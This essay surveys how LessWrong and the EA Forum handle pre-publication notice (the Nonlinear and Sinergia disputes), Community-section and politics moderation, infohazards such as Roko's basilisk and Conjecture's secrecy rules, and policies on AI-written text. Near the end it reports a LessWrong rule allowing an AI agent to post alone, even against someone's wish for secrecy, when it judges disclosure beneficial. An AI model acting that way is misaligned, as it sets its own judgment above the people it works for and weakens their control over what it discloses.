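Pace faced these questions himself when he investigated Nonlinear. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), he reported that former employees Alice and Chloe had described very low pay, isolation and threats of retaliation. He spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation and interviewed 10 to 15 people. He warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information about the founders and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

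Pace first discussed the former employees with Kat Woods, one of the founders, in March 2023. After Alice and Chloe gave him permission to publish, he sent the founders a long list of concerns and spoke with Woods, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz for about three hours. Pace then paraphrased their answers in writing, and Emerson Spartz called the result a "Good summary!"

Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence, and Pace and his colleagues at Lightcone refused. Nonlinear told them by email that "if published as is we intend to pursue legal action for libel" against Pace and Lightcone. Pace published on September 6.

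Nonlinear later said it had only wanted Pace to look at its evidence first and had not tried to stop him from publishing. Some users found the email contradictory because it was a request for more time but also seemed to threaten a lawsuit if Pace waited and then published the same text. Another user thought Lightcone was inconsistent because it objected to legal threats in a high-trust community but wouldn't wait a week to see evidence. Spartz had not carried out the threat when users argued about it afterwards.

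Within a week of publishing his accusations, Pace added a note that Nonlinear disputed 85 of his claims and intended to respond. Spartz had asked in a comment for a notice at the top of the post because Nonlinear's replies kept getting "buried". He said people were mistaking Pace's paraphrase for Nonlinear's entire response. Nonlinear published its full reply on December 12, three months after the accusations.

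### What another week would have changed

Nonlinear believed its documents would have disproved many of the accusations in Pace's post before anyone read it. For example, Alice said that when she was ill with COVID, nobody in the house would go out to get her vegan food, so she barely ate for two days. *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023) denies this and says the founders spent days getting her food, although all three were ill or injured. It also says they had vegan food in the house, which Woods offered to cook. The post now includes a shorter version of Nonlinear's account, along with Alice's denial that she received the vegan burgers the founders said they had bought.

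Someone on Lightcone's side later conceded that it was "pretty plausible" they should have waited, and said the decision had been difficult. This person didn't expect Nonlinear's evidence to have been very convincing, and thought the legal threat and other pressure made the refusal to wait understandable. Pace wrote that his view didn't depend on Alice alone, because Chloe had reported many of the same problems and people generally trusted her word. He was most concerned that Nonlinear had tried to stop its former employees from speaking.

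*Effective Aspersions* criticizes the investigation from the perspective of an outsider who had never heard of Pace or Nonlinear. One critic in the surrounding debate argued that Pace couldn't judge the evidence before seeing it, and that a legal threat didn't excuse him from looking. Critics also complained that the main conversation with Nonlinear took place less than a week before the planned publication date. Lightcone's side replied that it had first raised the accusations many months earlier. One of Pace's defenders thought the founders would have mentioned any disastrous error during their three-hour call.

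That defense is weaker for errors that someone can only prove with old messages or receipts. The former employees had left Nonlinear in the summer of 2022, so waiting another week would have added little to the delay, but it might have exposed two people who feared retaliation to more pressure. One user thought Pace should probably have waited because he was reporting events he hadn't witnessed, but would have felt differently if Alice or Chloe had written the post.

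Another participant proposed a compromise for this kind of reporting. The critic would share only the part of the draft containing factual claims and agree on a deadline in advance. The organization would send evidence against a few claims it considered most clearly wrong. If it couldn't make a good case on those within a few days, the critic could reasonably assume the rest of its promised evidence was bluster. This would have been a fair test of Nonlinear's objections without an open-ended delay.

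### A dispute over one day's notice

The best-documented case from 2025 involved an animal charity. In February, Vetted Causes, a volunteer-run group, posted *Request for Guidance* on the EA Forum, saying it had published two charity reviews without contacting the charities and asking what it should do in future. Users recommended giving notice. On March 26, the group told its next subject, Sinergia Animal, that it planned to publish another article. It offered to show Sinergia the text 24 hours before publication, or earlier if Sinergia preferred.

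Vetted Causes sent the draft on the morning of April 9 and planned to publish it on April 10. Sinergia complained that the group had refused its request to check on deadlines. Vetted Causes said the email history contained no such request, and that Sinergia had given it only 24 hours to read a much longer response to an earlier review.

A commenter on the April *Request for Guidance* thought Vetted Causes should have given Sinergia enough time, probably a week, to respond without putting aside all its other work. The commenter also wanted Vetted Causes to say when the draft would arrive, and whether it would consider corrections or was only giving Sinergia time to prepare a public reply.

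## Keeping community disputes and politics off the front page

LessWrong and the EA Forum both allow posts about politics and community disputes, but keep many of them off the front page. The same rules affect posts about AI companies, regulation and elections. Critics who give notice before publishing can still lose most of their readers if a moderator puts the post where few people look.

### LessWrong's front page

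The reluctance to discuss politics is older than LessWrong. In 2007, on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky advised people writing about rationality not to take examples from current politics if they could avoid it, because readers would defend their own side and miss the point. If the point was itself political, he suggested using a historical example, such as the French Revolution.

LessWrong's team applied a similar idea to whole posts after the relaunch. *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) reserves personal blogs for subjects that shouldn't be prominent for new users, including politics, discussion of the community for its own sake, and calls to action that try to persuade rather than explain. An argument between insiders therefore belongs on a personal blog even if it is a good one.

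The moderators have disagreed about whether political posts that are likely to stay relevant belong on the front page. At one point Habryka and Ruby leaned towards allowing them, while a colleague wanted to keep them on personal blogs. One test was whether the author could explain why the question would still matter in ten years. Moderators also sometimes hide comments on personal blog posts from the homepage's feed of recent discussion, partly so that newcomers don't see a heated argument first.

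An older announcement, LessWrong's *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, gives another reason for keeping politics off the front page. People who find politics boring, fear for their reputations or don't want to attract attacks may leave a forum that becomes political, even if they like everything else about it.

### The EA Forum's politics policy

The EA Forum's moderators set out their policy during a US presidential campaign. They accepted that politics mattered for improving the world, but thought partisan discussion polarized forums and took up too much of their attention. They classify political posts as follows:

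| Post | Category |
|---|---|
| Supports or opposes a particular candidate | Personal blog |
| Neutrally asks for opinions on a candidate | Personal blog |
| Discusses a policy with only a tenuous connection to the main EA causes | Personal blog |
| Proposes a way to evaluate any candidate | Frontpage |
| Discusses a policy directly connected to a core EA cause | Frontpage |

They also reserved the right to make exceptions, for example if the "Destroy Human Civilization" party was leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country. One user objected that the forum had no official list of main causes and no explanation of how tenuous a connection had to be. The user thought the community was restrained enough to handle politics and proposed a trial period without the restriction.

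Rendall (2024), in *Politics and the EA Forum*, described how the policy affected him on the day of the US presidential election. He had written a post comparing the two candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States, and urging Americans to vote for one of them. After about an hour it had 23 karma. Soon afterwards it was moved to the personal blog category and started to attract less attention. Posts usually fade over days, not hours, so the move was probably the main cause of the drop.

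Rendall believed the election would almost surely matter more to effective altruists' causes than anything else that year. A commenter on *Politics and the EA Forum* found the policy strange because the posts about Nonlinear had also polarized people and taken up a lot of attention. By then, the forum had a separate section for such disputes.

### Why community posts got so many votes

The EA Forum's team proposed the Community section in early 2023 because it thought karma gave too much prominence to topics everyone has an opinion on. Suppose a forum has 300 readers, with 100 interested mainly in AI, 100 in animal welfare and 100 in global health. An excellent technical post about AI gets upvotes from 60 of the 100 AI readers. A dispute about who should get into a conference interests everyone a little and gets upvotes from 90 of the 300. The dispute ranks higher, although only 30% of its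 audience upvoted it, compared with 60% for the technical post. It will probably get more comments too, since few people can judge the technical post.

This can happen even if every reader thinks AI research is more important than conferences. The team had also heard from people who got drawn into arguments they didn't consider important, or who hesitated to show the forum to newcomers because it seemed mostly about the community.

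*“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a month-long test on February 10. FTX had collapsed three months earlier, several other scandals had followed, and *Doing EA Better* had just started a long argument about how the movement was run. *The 'community' tag is problematic* (Arepo, 2025) claimed that the forum had introduced the tag to separate out posts about FTX.

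Lorenzo Buonanno, a former moderator, doubted this. Arepo conceded that he had probably misremembered, but still thought the 2023 change was in effect a way to play down controversy. Lizka then wrote that much of the thinking behind the change predated the collapse, and the forum's history supports her. The team had been hearing complaints for over a year, and in June 2022 it had made community posts less prominent for new and logged-out users. Julia Wise, an advisor to the moderators, pointed out that community posts had their own page in 2019. The scandals may well explain why so many users welcomed the change.

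### Who decides, and what visitors see

The test covered posts that mattered mainly because of their effect on the EA community, as opposed to a field of research or practical work. The forum later adopted a longer definition. A post belongs under Community if it meets any one of these criteria:

- It is about effective altruism as a cultural phenomenon, not as a project of doing good.
- It is about norms, attitudes or practices the author wants to see more or less of in the community.
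- It would be irrelevant to someone who wants to do good effectively but isn't interested in the community.
- It concerns an ongoing conversation, scandal or debate that wouldn't be relevant to someone who doesn't care about the community.

At first, only moderators and facilitators could apply the tag, because the team worried that authors would try to avoid it. Buonanno said in 2025 that authors could also tag their own posts as they published them. That September, Will Aldred, a current moderator, wrote that the team had tried using language models to tag posts but had found none accurate enough to rely on.

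In *Jan Kulveit's quick takes*, a member of the forum's staff told Kulveit, whose post had received the Community tag, that a language model was making most of the decisions about Community posts with "a bit of human oversight". The staff member thought the model made too many mistakes but hadn't found time to fix it.

Kulveit's post was about different ideas of charity and the confusion they cause. He said it concerned ideas, not people or organizations, and he suspected that moderators were using the tag for subjects they wanted people to think about less. He moved the post to LessWrong in protest. The staff member thought the tag was arguable because the post referred to past criticisms of effective altruism that an outsider wouldn't know about. Kulveit answered that such a broad reading of the fourth criterion could cover any controversy or criticism. After reading the post more closely,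 the staff member was still undecided and asked a colleague for a deciding vote. The colleague voted against the tag, so they removed it.

During the test, Community posts appeared in a section farther down the home page, which showed three at a time. Comments on these posts no longer appeared in the recent discussion feed by default. In March 2023 the team also closed the section by default, so a first-time visitor would see only its heading. The section stays open for anyone who opens it, and users can change their filters to put Community posts back in the main list. Since April 2023 they have also been able to hide the section completely.

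### Engagement before and after

During the test, engagement was 7% lower across the whole forum and 8% lower on Community posts than in the month before [Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023, *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*].

These two figures imply that the section hardly changed how people divided their time. If Community posts had accounted for 40% of engagement before the test, their share would have fallen to about 39.6% during it. This was reassuring for anyone who feared that important discussions would disappear, but it also makes it doubtful that the section moved much attention to research. One user saw a tension between the team's claims that people were glad to spend less time on community disputes and that engagement with those disputes had barely fallen.

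The team used the figures mainly to check that nothing had gone badly wrong. It relied more on at least 20 interviews and a survey with 45 responses. In the survey, 73% rated the change 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7. This is good evidence that many active users liked the change, but the interviews and survey couldn't measure how many people had missed a criticism they would have wanted to read.

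A commenter pointed out that comparing two months can't show what caused a change, and suggested an A/B test, in which some users would get the new page and others the old one. News could also have affected the result, since people have less to argue about in a month with fewer scandals. Lizka wrote that she wished the team had made concrete predictions beforehand. The test also ended before the team closed the section by default, a change that probably made a bigger difference to newcomers.

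Lizka later said the section had probably reduced engagement with Community posts, though she said its purpose was to stop them from crowding out other discussions and to make the forum less stressful to use, not to reduce engagement. By mid-2023, the Community posts she had chosen for the forum's email digest still averaged about 100 karma, compared with about 80 for the other posts she had chosen. Cheng's complaint in 2026 that drama brought the most engagement suggests that the section had not solved the underlying problem.

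### Criticism of funders and leaders

In the first week of the test, a user worried that the section would automatically give criticism of effective altruism "second-class status". A participant in the discussion with Kulveit also expected posts tagged as criticism to have the Community tag unusually often, in which case making Community posts less visible would hide criticism more than other writing. The participant offered to check this with data from the site but had not done so.

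Someone replied that only criticism of the community should get the tag, not criticism of its ideas. This would help an author who thinks effective altruists are wrong about the value of future generations, but not one who thinks a funder has too much power, because that is a claim about how the community works.

The forum's team had considered this problem in 2023, when it thought about leaving some organizations' updates out of the Community section. It decided against this because posts criticizing those organizations would have stayed in. That was the right decision, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In August 2025, under Arepo's post, Vaidehi Agarwalla noted that an opinion piece arguing that the AI safety pipeline had too many researchers was under Community, while a post by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker arguing for more work to build up the field was not. This made the grantmaker's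 post easier to find.

Arepo suspected that posts by CEA and its close supporters were less likely to get the tag. He gave one example, which got the tag soon after he complained. A few cases aren't enough to show a bias, and another user noted that Arepo had picked hard ones. To test for bias, the forum could have people classify a random sample of posts without knowing who wrote them, then compare their decisions with its own.

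Defenders of the section say it doesn't bury posts. Readers can find Community posts in the list of all posts, on topic pages and on authors' profiles, and Lizka used to share the best ones in the digest. Someone who often classified posts added that there were fewer Community posts each day, so each stayed visible in the section for longer. They thought the tag might sometimes increase engagement but hadn't looked at the statistics. Another staff member agreed that newcomers would see fewer of these posts and said this was intentional.

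The strongest argument for the section is still that votes had misallocated attention. A user called howdoyousay disagreed, arguing that people's interest in disputes showed what was troubling them, and that the months after a scandal were a rare opportunity for change because dissent was more acceptable then. The example with 300 readers shows why votes can favor disputes, but the section treats all disputes alike, even though a careful investigation of a major funder may matter far more to people's work than a complaint about conference admissions.

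Users suggested several ways to make the decisions more trustworthy. One wanted stewards independent of CEA. Another proposed that a language model classify posts and that its instructions be published, so that anyone could check how it applied the criteria. The second proposal would suit a forum with so few staff, as long as people could still appeal the model's mistakes.

### One post, two classifications

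Suppose a writer discovers that the board of an AI laboratory can't dismiss its chief executive. A post asking whether the board could stop the release of a dangerous model would probably go on the EA Forum's front page. A post using the same evidence to ask why effective altruists keep recommending jobs at the laboratory would probably go under Community, because it is about practices the author wants the community to change.

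| Reader | If classed as frontpage | If classed as Community |
|---|---|---|
| First-time visitor | Sees the title in the main list while it ranks high enough | Sees only the heading of a closed section |
| Regular user who keeps the section open | Sees the title in the main list | Sees the title if it is one of the three on display |
| User who has hidden the section | Sees the title in the main list | Doesn't see it on the home page |
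| User browsing all posts | Can find it | Can find it, unless they have hidden Community posts there |

The classification matters most for people who know little about effective altruism, such as an official who visits the forum to read about AI companies. It also gives the writer a reason to leave out the part about the community's responsibility.

A real case from August 2025 was at least as debatable. The forum filed under Community a working document on whether Anthropic, an AI company, had accelerated AI development or weakened policy efforts. Judging by its title, the document would have interested many people who care about AI policy but not about the effective altruism movement.

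### AI policy and elections

The EA Forum's politics policy works best when a cause is easy to separate from an election, which is often not the case in AI policy. An analysis of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report safety incidents, can go on the front page because it concerns a core cause. Moderators would have to make an exception to allow an argument for electing the legislator who sponsored the act.

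Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, made that second argument on both forums. Bores, a New York state legislator, was running for Congress, and Neyman considered the campaign one of the most cost-effective donation opportunities he had ever encountered. The post reached 103 karma on the EA Forum. In the LessWrong version, Neyman said he was aiming for an unbiased assessment and asked for arguments against donating. LessWrong's distinction between explaining and persuading is hard to apply to a post like this, because it was both an appeal for money and an estimate of how much good the money would do.

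Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* appeared on LessWrong about two months before the June 23, 2026 primary. It became an episode of a podcast that includes every curated LessWrong post and every post with at least 125 karma. Political writing can therefore reach a large audience on LessWrong if enough readers vote for it.

LessWrong has also put advocacy on its front page. Dickens (2025) argued in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that AI policy and advocacy were more neglected than technical safety research, and the post had a frontpage label despite the date in its title. One EA Forum user thought LessWrong was more permissive in general and complained that the EA Forum took political posts off the front page while LessWrong didn't.

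The EA Forum's policy was harder to apply in early 2026, when users voted on a topic for a week of debate. They chose the claim that countering democratic backsliding had become more urgent than more traditional concerns about the long-term future. Tremlett had warned in *All of Toby Tremlett🔹's Comments + Replies* that such a debate would have to avoid specifics and would need active moderation, and that he might disqualify the topic if the team couldn't manage it. After the vote, he delayed announcing a winner until he knew which topics the policy allowed.

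Several users wanted the debate to go ahead. One thought the topic was directly connected to an EA cause and so didn't break the rules. Another said that refusing even to discuss it would be evidence that effective altruists were out of touch with the real world. The person who had led the work on developing the policy also recommended an exception, at least as a test. They argued that a US government that wanted to cut foreign aid drastically and speed up AI with little regard for safety was a natural subject for effective altruists, even without considering democracy. Tremlett thanked them for their comments and promised an update later that month.

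## Withholding dangerous information and capabilities ideas

When a moderator moves a post off the front page, people can still find and read it. But forum users think some information is too dangerous to post at all. They call such information an infohazard, short for "information hazard", a term from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Three meanings of one word

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He deliberately excluded false information. The danger can come from detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also be dangerous, because an attacker with countless options learns which ones experts fear most. Bostrom set out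 to catalog these harms and didn't try to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

Forum users apply "infohazard" to at least three different things:

| Kind of information | Who might suffer | Purpose of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that helps someone do harm | The public | To keep it from the few people who would misuse it |
| An idea that speeds up AI capabilities | Everyone, if AI becomes powerful before anyone can make it safe | To keep it from AI developers, most of whom mean no harm |
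| An idea said to harm whoever reads it | The reader | To spare people the idea itself |

A warning at the top of a post may be enough for an idea that harms only its readers, since they can decide whether to read on, but it would be useless for a weapon design, which can harm other people.

Yudkowsky objected to this confusion in a July 2022 post, "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info", which is listed on LessWrong's *Information hazards* page. Some users now say "exfohazard" for information that endangers people other than the reader, but "infohazard" is still common for all three.

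### Roko's basilisk

The forums' best-known infohazard is an argument that was supposed to endanger anyone who read it. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* page, a LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI with humanity's best interests at heart would want people to build it as soon as possible, so it might punish anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reduce them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

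Most commenters rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for decisions they have already made. Some decision theories that LessWrong users discussed allow for threats across time, but only between parties who know a great deal about each other's reasoning, and nobody knows that much about a future AI.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for several years. He said he didn't want the post to give people nightmares, which Roko said one person at Yudkowsky's institute had already had. He also said that imagining such blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to carry out their threats.

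The ban made the argument famous. Editors of RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, inferred that the forum's users believed it. They also thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he had been attacking them. LessWrong's users couldn't explain this on their own site. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* ran an article on the basilisk, and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it. The Alignment Forum page points out that outside writers who said LessWrong's users took the argument seriously had no evidence except the moderation. In a discussion called *Today’s xkcd*, one user thought Yudkowsky couldn't complain that people had learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong for years. Some mistakes still circulate, and IFLScience's *Roko’s Basilisk*, for example, attributes Roko's sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky.

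Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had acted "very foolishly". He said he had been shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people and immediately posted it on the public internet. He hadn't thought Roko's version could work, but he had feared that some variant might, and he regretted not making this clear.

This explanation is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, but readers then had good reason to conclude that the idea frightened him. His comment was partly in capital letters and warned that the post might give superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil. The nightmares were a more ordinary problem, because bad arguments can upset people too. A warning and a clear refutation would probably have helped distressed readers more than a ban. Yet Yudkowsky also wrote that, as a general rule, experts shouldn't explain why a suspected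 infohazard fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. Under that rule, experts wouldn't tell people frightened by a bad argument what was wrong with it.

### What moderators remove

*Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020), by Ben Pace, appears to be the fullest public account of LessWrong's practice. Pace wrote that if someone posted their best guess at how to make a pathogen that could kill at least 1% of the world's population, he would move the post back into the author's drafts, then talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about such risks. If the author didn't care about the possible damage, Pace would keep the material off LessWrong, partly because the site ranks well in search engines. He knew of only one other category of information that specialists in catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing, which was weaknesses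 an adversary could currently exploit.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two LessWrong users criticized the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in a post, and someone asked Pace to take the criticism down as an infohazard. As Pace understood it, the fear was that people would stop trusting the agency and later ignore a quarantine. He refused, replying that readers needed to know when they could rely on the CDC's advice and that institutions are most likely to improve during a crisis. He thought public criticism of powerful institutions was healthy even when lives were at stake.

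He did imagine removing articles on how to escape a quarantine, but later added that this example was less clear than he had thought, because people who gave such advice might be protesting against a government they distrusted.

One of the post's critics replied that Pace had misunderstood the complaint. The critic had objected to factual errors and to the claim that people who knew nothing about COVID-19 would be better off ignoring the CDC. Another participant had thought the objection was that the post was true but harmful. Pace had added to the confusion by writing that an argument with a false conclusion is an infohazard, which it isn't under Bostrom's definition. Critics could correct a false post in the comments, so they needed to argue for secrecy only if the post was true.

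Pace's essay gives authors little guidance on AI capabilities. He wrote that the team had thought about features for discussing and vetting sensitive posts privately, but he didn't give a rule for which ideas needed this. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry also leaves the general question open, saying that whether to suppress hazardous information depends on a person's moral views and on what suppression is likely to achieve.

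*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, an informal guide on the EA Forum, suggests that authors drop an idea if the risk is too high, watch whether other people are close to finding it, and avoid anything that would lead them to it. It also warns authors not to assume that information is widely known just because they know it. A contributor to the guide asked how authors should choose the people they consult, and whether this would give some people unfair access. Authors can ask a moderator or an experienced researcher, but whether to share a capabilities idea is mostly a matter of conscience.

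### Kosoy's questions

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought individual researchers shouldn't have to work out for themselves how to handle potentially dangerous results. In *Needed*, a post calling for an "AI infohazard policy", Kosoy (2020) asked how researchers should decide what to publish, whom they could consult, and what to do with a result that seemed too dangerous to release. She expected most safety research to be public, because no group was likely to solve the problem alone. She thought secrecy would make more sense later if one group came close to building a safe, highly capable AI by itself.

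One commenter proposed a way to compare the benefits and risks of publishing. Suppose the whole field makes 1 unit of progress on safety for every 10 on capabilities. A paper that adds 1 unit of safety and 5 of capabilities makes AI more powerful, but it still improves the chance that safety will be ready in time, because its ratio is better than the field's. However, nobody can measure either kind of progress in such units, and a paper's main use may become clear only years later.

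Another commenter wanted the wider machine-learning community to help write any guidelines, since the rules would affect its members' work. Kosoy disagreed. She wanted rules for her own research and similar work, and she wanted to keep dangerous results from the broader AI community. Her position is consistent, but it means not consulting the people best placed to say whether an idea is new or useful.

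### Conjecture's policy

By late 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture had published detailed rules for its staff on withholding information. The rules covered only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, and explicitly excluded information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

Every project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with named groups, such as another safety organization. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the default was to agree. Publishing a private project required the consent of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company was still recruiting these outsiders and named Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano among its examples. An employee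 who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job.

Under the rules, employees were not even supposed to reveal that Conjecture was interested in a published method for training AI faster, because this might draw other developers' attention to it.

Conjecture justified its strictness by calculating the chance that all 30 people in a group would keep every secret. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% likely to do so, 21% if each is 95% likely, and 4% if each is 90% likely.

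One reader complained that these rules explained how to keep information secret but not how to decide which information should be secret. Conjecture gave a few examples of presumptive infohazards and otherwise left the decision mostly to project leaders and its infohazard coordinator, Connor Leahy, who also led the company. It planned to write better guidelines after a few months of trying the policy.

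### Should safety researchers publish?

The argument became more concrete in 2023 with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a LessWrong post about research into how neural networks compute their answers. Such work could help researchers detect a deceptive AI, but also build a more capable one. The post suggested showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

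One reason for the post *Interpretability externalities case study* was H3, a new language model design whose developers had drawn on interpretability research. One commenter thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, and said that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks have failed to beat simpler methods with more computing power.

One commenter on the 2023 post thought interpretability results should clearly be published, because so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that sharing results would help safety more. The commenter also thought LessWrong rewarded people too much for being cautious about capabilities. Another replied that interpretability seemed harmless only because it didn't work well yet. They argued that anyone who understood a network well enough to make it safe would probably also know how to improve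 it, just as the same physics underlies nuclear reactors and bombs.

Others worried about the drawbacks of secrecy. Software tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, which can't happen if only a trusted group has access. One user preferred a world in which capabilities arrived six months sooner but developers could routinely look inside their models. An academic at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit colleagues who would otherwise publish capabilities research, but they would be unlikely to join a field that stopped them from publishing.

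The researchers largely chose openness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly set out the field's unsolved questions. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, cites the improvements that have come from studying models' internal workings as a reason to value such research, though people in the 2023 debate had cited the same effect as a danger.

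Some people still wanted more secrecy. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that almost any idea about AI might be dangerous. She thought that building a superintelligence was much easier than building a safe one, and that the people trying to build any kind had far more staff and money than those trying to build a safe one. She wanted researchers to share their ideas only with trusted colleagues.

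### What the large laboratories changed

Kosoy and Conjecture were trying to stop safety researchers from giving useful ideas to capabilities developers. Large companies now lead most capabilities work, and they test many ideas without publishing them. An independent researcher who withholds an idea may be hiding something that several of these companies already know. If so, secrecy barely slows the companies and keeps other independent researchers from learning from the idea.

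A forum post can still spread a technique from one laboratory to its competitors, or show developers which of many known methods is worth trying. But the companies now make the most consequential decisions about disclosure internally, and forum moderators have no authority over them.

Commenters had already disagreed in 2023 about how far to trust those decisions. One noted that Anthropic published the most interpretability research while also trying to build more capable AI, and suspected that its interpretability team felt pressure to produce useful insights for the rest of the company. Another replied that the team probably chose its own research. Neither had direct evidence, and a forum policy wouldn't have settled the question.

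### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of careful people can publish something dangerous if each of them can act alone. Suppose ten researchers have the same idea, and publishing it would do harm. Each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and will publish it if they do.

If each of ten people has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With 30 people, it rises to about 79%. Forum users call this the unilateralist's curse, because the person who most underestimates the danger makes the decision for everyone.

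Consulting other people helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If the ten agree to publish only when two of three reviewers approve, and each reviewer has the same 5% chance of error, the risk falls to about 0.7%. But it stays at 5% if the reviewers share an assumption that leads them all to the same mistake. The outsiders Conjecture suggested disagreed about a lot, but they all took the danger from advanced AI seriously. They might well have caught an idea that one employee wrongly thought was safe, but they would have been less likely to notice if the whole group was exaggerating the danger.

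A rule that gives everyone a veto produces the opposite problem. Suppose an idea is safe and useful, but each of ten people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If one objection can stop publication, the group will suppress the idea about 40% of the time. Conjecture's requirement that every project member consent carried this risk, though it may have been worth taking for a catastrophic secret.

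In a 2023 post listed on LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis proposed that people shouldn't share other alignment researchers' information if it would be dangerous according to someone else's view of AI risk, even if they disagreed with that view. A commenter called this a terrible policy because it would let one person with no connection to a project stop others from discussing it. The commenter was willing to keep a secret when asked and to consider other people's worries, but wanted to make the final judgment.

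Publication is usually irreversible, while researchers can release a withheld idea later. This is a good reason to be cautious about publishing anything that could kill millions of people. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a modest improvement in AI training that other developers are likely to find soon.

### Claims that nobody can check

Secrecy can also protect bad arguments. If someone says that a catastrophe is likely but that the reasons are too dangerous to publish, readers can't tell a strong case from a weak one. This is a practical problem for people who divide money between preventing engineered pandemics and reducing AI risks. They need to know how likely each threat is to cause human extinction, but biosecurity specialists are reluctant to discuss detailed scenarios. Funders and officials may have to rely on the judgment of a few senior people, and outsiders who doubt that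 judgment can't examine the reasoning behind it.

Calling something an "infohazard" can end a debate. During the original argument about Roko's post, one user warned that without nearly airtight reasoning, people could justify almost anything by claiming that the alternative might increase the chance of a dangerous AI. Someone who calls information hazardous may be sincere, but anyone who wants to test the claim has to ask for that information, and may look reckless for asking.

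Bostrom was aware of this danger. He wrote, in a passage that Pace quoted in defense of the CDC post, that the strongest argument for near-absolute freedom of speech might itself be an information hazard. People who make convenient exceptions to the rule of telling the truth may weaken the rule for everyone.

Critics could still partly check an argument if they knew which part was missing. An author could publish everything except the dangerous details and show those privately to a skeptic, who could then report whether the conclusion followed without revealing them. If someone asked directly, Conjecture's staff were supposed to admit that they were withholding information and explain why. But the company advised them that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that any infohazards existed, so an outsider might never know to ask.

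## Rules for text written by AI

Much of the new writing submitted to LessWrong in 2025 came partly or wholly from language models. The site's team introduced rules on such text in March 2025 and replaced most of them a year later. The EA Forum published its own policy in May 2026 and changed its central part within two months.

### LessWrong's two policies

In *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, the moderators barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could have a model help with writing or research if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They could ignore these standards for AI text in a labelled, collapsible section, as long as the rest of the post made sense without it.

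Under the policy, an AI agent (a program that can act by itself) normally needs a human collaborator who puts in real effort and vouches for the work. But it may post alone if it has good reason to think that publishing little-known information it has would substantially improve humanity's future, even if someone wants the information kept secret. One commenter wanted this exception to also cover posts that would help animals or AIs. The team left the exception unchanged in 2026.

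The rest of the policy didn't last. In March 2026, the moderators wrote in *New LessWrong editor, also an update to our LLM policy* that the rule about style had amounted to a "de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

Under the new policy, "LLM output" includes text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. All of it has to go in an LLM content block, which names the model. Authors don't need a block for text that a model edited only lightly, for computer code, or for their own writing about things they found out with a model's help. The moderators didn't define "substantially" and said they would know it when they saw it.

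The software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, even if they come from approved users. The moderators also lowered the threshold, without saying what it was. Text inside a content block doesn't count toward the score, but new users are still unlikely to get a post approved if most of it is in blocks.

One moderator called the new policy almost strictly more permissive than the old one. This is true of the written rules, but established users who had been ignoring the old rules may well have found the new policy stricter.

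### Why it matters who wrote a sentence

The moderators took their main reason from "LLM-generated text is not testimony", an essay by a user named Tsvi. Tsvi argues that people read each other's words largely to learn what is going on in the writer's mind. Text from a language model, at least as of 2025, has no such mind behind it, so nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

For the moderators, it was enough that the words came from someone or something other than the named author, and they didn't rely on the claim about minds. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about a claim should not hear that the author never wrote that sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident. Editing by a model can cause the same problem by adding qualifiers and swapping words in ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing.

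A commenter objected that human writing doesn't meet this standard either, since people often reread their own work and find it isn't what they meant. The reply was that this happens much more with text from a model.

Arnold gave a different reason in his partly dissenting comment. He was less worried about false statements beginning with "I" than about writers' implicit promise that each thing they say is interesting and adds to a larger conversation.

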